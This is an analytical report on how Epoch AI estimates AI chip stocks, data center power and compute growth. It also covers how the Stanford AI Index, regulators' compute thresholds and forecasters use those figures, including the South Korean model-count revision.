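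Epoch checked these shares against the companies' capital spending. Analysts had put Meta's share at about 11% in 2024. If that had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's spending just as Meta was investing heavily in AI, so Epoch raised the share. It assigns chips made for the Chinese market to Chinese buyers as a group and does not explicitly model smuggled chips.

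Data center power helps estimate how much computing capacity a developer uses, whoever owns the chips. OpenAI disclosed the total power capacity of its data centers, which Epoch AI converted to about 1.7 million H100 equivalents (H100e).

### Estimating a data center from satellite images

Epoch AI finds data centers through company announcements, news, social media and other databases, then looks for them in satellite images. A modern AI data center usually has rows of cooling units outside or on the roof, backup generators along its sides and an electrical substation nearby. Older images show when workers cleared the land and finished the roofs.

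Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much power the building can use. Staff identify the type of cooling, then count the units and measure or count their fans. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts this into cooling capacity. Epoch then calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

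total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power that a data center's computing equipment uses. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the facility's total power to its IT power. Unless it has better information, Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for very large cloud companies and 1.4 for others.

At a Google data center in Omaha, for example, Epoch staff counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, close to the roughly 212 MW calculated from the water flow listed in a permit.

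Permits can also show the number of buildings planned and the capacity of the backup generators. Generator capacity used to be a good guide to a site's full power, but the largest AI data centers increasingly have too little backup to run at full load.

The next step is to work out the number of chips:

chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for servers and other IT equipment)

If an Amazon site has 100 MW of IT power and uses Trainium2 chips, rated at 500 watts, it would hold about 115,000 chips, or 77,000 H100e, at Epoch's usual overhead of 1.74 for non-Nvidia chips. With Google's TPU v6e, rated at 380 watts, the same site would hold about 151,000 chips, or 140,000 H100e. The type of chip can therefore matter more than a moderate error in the power estimate. Epoch often doesn't know which type a site uses, so it infers the type from what the owner was buying one quarter earlier.

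Epoch estimates that a data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion is for servers and networking and $12 billion is for construction and land. At this rate, the 100 MW site would cost $3.8 billion whichever chips it used. The rate probably suits Nvidia sites best. Trainium2 chips cost Amazon about $4,000 each, so 115,000 of them would cost $460 million, far below the $2.6 billion included for servers and networking.

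Epoch gives several error ranges for power. The specifications of cooling products suggest that true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure. The model's results were between 77% and 118% of other estimates, where Epoch had them. This comparison makes the model look somewhat more accurate than it is, because Epoch had used the same estimates to tune it. More broadly, Epoch estimates that its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time.

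Misidentifying the equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch's cooling model once gave 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because staff had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. They noticed the mistake because 1.5 GW was impossible for a building of that size. The model does not cover Amazon's standard data centers because they have no obvious fans outside.

### The 2025 study of AI supercomputers

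Before the satellite work, Epoch's main evidence on large sites came from the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which listed 501 systems from 2019 to early 2025. Systems were included if they were on a single campus and had at least 1% of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer at the time. The dataset covered only 10–20% of world capacity, but it included about half of the systems used for the 25 largest training runs.

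For the growth rates, the researchers used the 57 systems that ranked in the world's top ten when they opened:

- Performance at 16-bit grew 2.5× a year (90% interval: 2.4× to 2.7×). The number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6× a year.
- Hardware cost grew 1.9× a year and power grew 2.0×.
- Performance per watt grew 1.34× a year, almost entirely because of better chips.

Companies' leading systems grew 2.7× a year, compared with 1.9× for those of governments and universities. Companies' share of the total performance in the dataset rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

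The record itself grew more slowly than the 2.5× rate, by only 1.9× a year from early 2019 to March 2025. The leader in early 2019 was Summit, a US government machine with 27,648 V100 chips and a speed of about 3.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s. (The paper gives 10^19 in a footnote, which must be a misprint, since it also puts the 2025 leader at over 50 times Summit's speed.) The leader in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, at 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s. The researchers found several systems from 2017 and 2018 far above their trend, and couldn't tell whether these really were the largest or the dataset was missing others.

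The power trend has held up well so far. Colossus needed about 300 MW in March 2025, and doubling every year would bring the largest site to about 1 GW by the end of 2026. The largest sites in Epoch's data centers dataset are now about that size. The researchers projected that the leading system in 2030 would need 9 GW, 2 million chips and $200 billion of hardware, and expected power to be the main constraint.

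### Do the chip and site estimates agree?

Trainium2 is the best test of Epoch's chip estimates because Epoch published its estimate before Amazon disclosed the number. Epoch started with two sites used by Anthropic, estimating that New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 714,000 chips and Madison, Mississippi, had 320,000 at the end of 2025. It then guessed that these sites held 70–85% of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips and that Anthropic used 60–90% of all Trainium2 chips. This gives a total of 1.9 million chips, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million.

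Epoch's first published estimate, in January 2026, was even higher, at 2.5 million. In a note in that month's data, Epoch said it was "relatively confident" the total exceeded 2 million. Amazon's figure of 1.4 million was inside the model's interval, but the published estimate was too high by a factor of 1.8.

The two sites would account for about 74% of Amazon's total, while the midpoints of Epoch's guesses imply 58%. The site estimates could therefore have been about right, with most of the error coming from the guesses about Amazon's other sites. This suggests that satellite-based estimates are more useful for setting a minimum for a company's chip count than for estimating the total.

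Sources can agree fairly closely about a single site. For the OpenAI data center in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of the power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and chose 147 MW.

Comparisons of the world totals are less informative because the datasets depend on one another. Epoch infers the chips at many sites from its ownership data, and it takes xAI's ownership from its data centers dataset. It also uses its estimates of chip sales to estimate that the data centers dataset covers 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity (90% interval: 30% to 79%), so errors in the sales estimates would make that percentage wrong too.

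Chips also take time to install. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but that only 12 or 16 million were running, depending on the delay assumed. Adding up data center capacity should therefore give a smaller total than adding up sales, even with perfect data.

Estimates of each country's share agree to some extent. In the supercomputer study, the United States had about 75% of performance and China 15%. Epoch AI's chip imports dataset, which uses customs and production records, gives shares of 72% and about 10% for chips since 2022.

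### Growth rates that sound alike

Several of Epoch's growth rates for hardware have similar names, and some even have the same value:

| What is growing | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total AI computing capacity | Since 2022 | 3.3× | 7 months |
| Total capacity of Nvidia chips | Since 2019 | 2.3× | 10 months |
| New capacity sold each quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
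| Largest single data center | Since August 2024 | 3.3× | 7 months |
| Leading AI supercomputers, 16-bit | 2019 to early 2025 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Capacity for running AI agents | One year | 4.6× | 5 months |
| 8-bit computing capacity | Same year | 2.6× | 9 months |
| Performance per dollar, leading chips | Earlier analysis | 1.3× | 2.6 years |
| Performance per dollar, weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | 1.49× | 1.7 years |

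The 3.3× and 2.5× rates differ mainly because they cover different periods. One is for total capacity and the other for new capacity, but that matters less, because the total grows at the same rate as sales if sales grow at a steady rate for long enough. In Epoch AI's data, chip sales rose from about 283,000 H100e in 2022 to over 10 million in 2025, so sales also grew about 3.3× a year over those three years.

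For projections, 2.5× is the better starting point because it is more recent. Epoch AI finds signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. They may only reflect a gap between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026.

The Nvidia rate of 2.3× is older. Epoch AI calculated it when Hopper chips made up 77% of Nvidia's total capacity, before Blackwell chips overtook them. Epoch AI's seven-month doubling time for the largest data center tracks only one site at a time, so it would not change if companies built many more sites of the same size.

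The two figures for performance per dollar answer different questions. When Epoch introduced its hardware catalogue, Epoch AI reported that leading chips were becoming 30% more cost-effective each year. The newer figure, from Epoch AI, covers everything that buyers bought in a quarter:

performance per dollar = total performance of chips sold ÷ total spending on them

This average can rise when buyers switch to better-value chips, even if no new chips are released and no prices fall. Epoch's 90% interval for the yearly growth is 36% to 66%, and comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40%. Unlike H100e, the calculation measures performance by multiplying each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in the number format, so the two measures can rank chips differently.

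Epoch's chip prices are hard to compare between designers because the price of an Nvidia chip includes Nvidia's profit, while for Google's and Amazon's chips Epoch uses what those companies pay their suppliers. On this basis, Trainium2 delivered 4.4 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 in late 2025. An outside customer renting Trainium2 from Amazon would see a smaller advantage, because Amazon adds a margin.

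Capacity for running AI agents, which Epoch AI measures with its inference index, grew faster than 8-bit capacity. Newer chips seem to have improved more in memory and communication than in arithmetic.

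## How the AI Index, governments and forecasters use the figures

Many readers see Epoch's figures in the AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) that compares AI research, investment and policy across countries. Some laws use training compute to define which models they cover, and forecasters use Epoch's growth rates in their own forecasting models.

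### What the AI Index takes from Epoch

HAI published the 2026 edition on April 13. One of its chapters, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), credits Epoch AI for charts of:

- notable models by country, sector, organization and type of release
- the parameters, training data, training time and training compute of those models
- the speed and energy efficiency of chips, and which chips developers used to train notable models
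- global computing capacity and the power capacity of AI data centers
- the power needed to train frontier models

Other charts in the chapter have different sources, which are credited under each chart. For example, the count of 5,427 data centers in the United States comes from Cloudscene and includes facilities of any size, while Epoch's dataset covers 96 large AI sites worldwide. The AI Index is also a client of Epoch AI, and in 2025 it commissioned some of the short analyses that Epoch calls "data insights".

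HAI first used a copy of Epoch's database from February 12, 2026. It later issued a revised edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), with a copy from April 22. The counts of notable models released in 2025 changed as follows:

| | First edition | Revised edition |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 59 |
| China | 30 | 35 |
| South Korea | 5 | 8 |
| Canada, France, Hong Kong, United Kingdom | 1 each | 1 each |
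| Singapore | not listed | 1 |
| All notable models | 95 | 102 |

Both editions warn that the list is "not a census", since Epoch's staff choose the models by hand. A model counts toward a country if at least one author of its paper works at an institution there, so it can count toward several countries.

The country figures rose by 18 in total, but the number of models rose by seven. So part of the increase probably came from changes to the countries recorded for existing models.

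### The South Korean revision

South Korea had objected to the Index before. According to 장 (2026) in the ZDNet Korea article *"韓 모델 또 누락"* ("Korean models left out again"), the 2024 edition credited the country with no foundation models (large general-purpose models), compared with 109 for the United States and 20 for China. The science ministry protested through the South Korean consulate in San Francisco and named five existing Korean models, including Naver's HyperCLOVA X and Samsung's Gauss. Foundation models are a different category from notable models, so that zero isn't comparable with the later counts. However, The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* (2026) reports that the 2024 edition listed no Korean models at all.

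The 2025 edition included one Korean model, LG's Exaone 3.5, which apparently placed Korea fourth in the world. The first version of the 2026 edition included five, four from LG and one from Naver. Epoch had listed three of the LG models by July 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korean Models Stand Out in the Era of Sovereign AI* (2025). The ministry announced that the five models put Korea third in the world, up from fourth, according to The Korea Times' *Korea ranks 3rd globally in key AI models* (2026).

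On April 23 the ministry said that the new edition had omitted some Korean models and that HAI would raise the count to eight, as DigitalToday (2026) reported. The ministry had an interest in the result because the three added models, from Upstage, SK Telecom and NC AI, all came out of its program to develop Korean foundation models.

HAI made the correction. Its revised chart shows eight Korean models and still credits Epoch, so the database seems to have changed by April 22, a day before the ministry's announcement. The request may well have prompted HAI to take a new copy of the database. It is less clear that the request caused Epoch to add the models, because the American and Chinese counts rose over the same ten weeks and Epoch often adds less prominent models months after their release.

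The correction from five models to eight did not affect South Korea's position, since both figures are far below China's total and far above those of the countries behind it, which have one model each. In an interview with 김 (2026), *스탠퍼드 AI인덱스 총괄* ("Head of the Stanford AI Index"), Sha Sajadieh, who leads the AI Index, also points out that it gives no overall ranking of countries. EconoTimes' *South Korea Targets Top-Three AI Status as Model Output Trails Rivals* (2026) still gave the old count of five in November 2026, seven months after the ministry's announcement.

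### Errors to avoid in the Index's charts

Both editions state that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024. The first edition counted 95 for 2025 and 98 for 2024. The revised 2025 total is 102, which is higher than the 2024 figure, but HAI did not change the sentence. Counts for the latest year usually start too low because small models need time to attract citations or users, so a slight fall is weak evidence of a real decline.

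The first edition also misdescribes its chart of the chips used for training. The text gives 84 as the number of notable models trained on Nvidia A100s in 2025, but the chart is cumulative and starts in 2017. The chart's numbers for all chips add up to 317, over three times the 95 notable models released in 2025.

The chart of global computing capacity must be missing some data for the fourth quarter of 2025. The total rises by 3.0 million H100e in the second quarter and by 3.9 million in the third, but by only 0.5 million in the fourth, from 16.54 to 17.07 million. Nvidia's part alone rises by 0.7 million in the fourth quarter, so the other designers' combined capacity would have had to fall, which is impossible for a cumulative total of chips sold.

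Epoch now estimates that about 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025, about 3.5 million more than the chart's third-quarter total. The apparent stall was therefore probably not real, although some of the difference may come from revisions to earlier quarters.

The chart's first and last years also give too high a growth rate. Capacity rises from 0.28 million H100e at the end of 2022 to 17.07 million three years later, or 3.9× a year, while the Index's text gives 3.3×. The chart leaves out chips sold before 2022 and includes designers other than Nvidia and Google only from 2024, so its early totals are too small.

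### Compute thresholds in law

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had extra duties, such as testing for serious risks and reporting incidents.

American rules have mostly used a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about models above that threshold, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule from the last days of the Biden administration, used the same threshold, and the Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, still use 10^26.

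Epoch's documented role is to count the models above each threshold, and it does not claim in its impact report to have helped choose either one. It tracks models above 10^25 FLOP and has projected how many will exceed higher thresholds, with input from an official in the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

Public estimates are often too uncertain to show whether a model is above a threshold. Even a Confident estimate of 5 × 10^25 FLOP covers a range from about 1.7 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26, which includes the American threshold. The Speculative range for GPT-4 includes both thresholds. Regulators therefore need the developer's own figure.

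### How many models will exceed them

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) begins with the largest training run in each future year:

compute of the largest run = hardware spending × FLOP/s per dollar × duration

In the median scenario, spending grows about 3× a year, speed per dollar 1.3× and run duration 1.13×. Multiplied together, these give growth of 4.4× a year, close to Epoch's estimate of the historical trend, 4.6×. Epoch then assumes the number of notable models with known compute grows 18% a year, and distributes their compute below that of the largest run roughly as in 2010–2024.

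Two outside researchers, Kumar and Manning (2025), start their forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* from the total computing power used for AI, which they project will grow about 4.1× a year. This is an average of two estimates, 3.4× and 6.3×, with the lower one weighted three times as heavily. They assign 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that.

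They then divide the training compute among models of different sizes. From 2017 to 2023, models ten times as large received about ten times as much compute in total, which implies roughly equal numbers of models in each tenfold size range. As the largest run grows, more of these ranges lie above a fixed threshold, so the number of models the threshold covers grows faster each year.

| Models above 10^26 FLOP | Epoch AI | Kumar and Manning |
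|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | 10 | n/a |
| Start of 2027 | About 30 (scenarios: 10 to 80) | n/a |
| Start of 2028 | 80 | n/a |
| End of 2028 | n/a | 81 (90% interval: 45 to 148) |
| Start of 2030 | 235 (scenarios: 61 to 528) | n/a |

Epoch expects the number of models to reach about 80 a year earlier than Kumar and Manning do. For the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 165 models by the end of 2028, with an interval of 103 to 306. The two projections are not fully independent because both rely on Epoch's notable models dataset, which misses many smaller models. In 2025, Epoch knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 were notable, and 84 of those had a specific compute estimate.

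Neither projection gives the number of models a law would cover. Epoch counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, but a regulator might count them separately. A law could also cover fewer models than projected. The EU's rules, for example, would not apply to a model available only in China.

The count so far is hard to compare with the projections. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning counted about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. One of the two was xAI's Grok 3, and Grok 4 joined them that July. Epoch projected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. That date is close, but nearly all the leading models of the past year lack a compute estimate. Anthropic has said that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, which suggests that the projection may be too high, although the statement covers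 only one developer.

Epoch warns that governments with a fixed threshold will have to supervise many more models or raise the threshold over time. Kumar and Manning also consider a moving threshold that would cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run. Their median forecast is that this rule would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. The rule would be hard to apply today without mandatory reporting.

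### Citations, model inputs and changed decisions

Most of the evidence for Epoch's influence comes from citations. Epoch AI counted 107 notable mentions in media and reports in 2025, twice as many as in 2024. Its examples include the International Energy Agency's report *Energy and AI* and a US Federal Reserve note on AI competition among advanced economies. Such citations show that official bodies consider the data good enough to use, but not whether they would have reached different conclusions without it.

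Epoch also did paid consulting for the EU AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute in 2025. This is evidence of demand for its expertise, but Epoch's impact report does not describe the advice or what either body did with it.

When forecasters use Epoch's data as an input, a change in the data can change their results. Kumar and Manning's forecast is a clear example because they explain how they used the dataset. Two other examples come from Epoch's 2025 impact survey:

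- Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project said his team used the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate the recent rate of software progress. That rate is a parameter in the team's model of when advanced AI will arrive and how fast it will then improve.
- Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving said Epoch's reports had been "a frequent source of parameter value estimates" for an updated analysis of AI timelines, which informs its grants.

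The AI Futures Project also published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid AI progress. Epoch lists the scenario's takeoff forecast among the works that cite Epoch, but does not say which of its figures the forecast uses.

These forecasters also draw on one another's work. The lower growth rate in Kumar and Manning's average comes from Romeo Dean, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and commented on a draft of Epoch's projection. Agreement between such forecasts is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams with separate data.

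Epoch's data can also settle forecasting questions if they are worded carefully. A question about how many notable Korean models were released in 2025 would have been answered with five in February 2026 and eight in late April. Such questions should name the dataset, the label and the date of the copy used to settle them. Questions about the largest training run also need a rule for models with no compute estimate.

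There is much less evidence that the figures have changed decisions. Philip Fox of the KIRA Center said its report on Germany's computing strategy relied heavily on the GPU clusters dataset and informed conversations with senior policymakers. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind said the company uses the method behind the capabilities index to understand its internal models, which supports "a wide variety of decision-making". Neither named a policy or decision that changed as a result.

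These statements and those from the two forecasters are testimonials that Epoch collected from users of its work and chose to publish. Some come from organizations that pay Epoch, including Coefficient Giving and Google DeepMind.

The South Korean case is better evidence of a changed decision. On June 30, 2026, the science ministry and the National Information Society Agency opened an AI policy center. According to 장, the government wants the center to keep organized records of Korean models and supply them to foreign organizations that compile indexes, instead of asking for corrections afterward. The center also has broader duties under South Korea's AI law, so the dispute was probably not the only reason for creating it. The dispute did influence the center's work, but the aim was to get Korean models counted, not to change how the government regulates or funds them.
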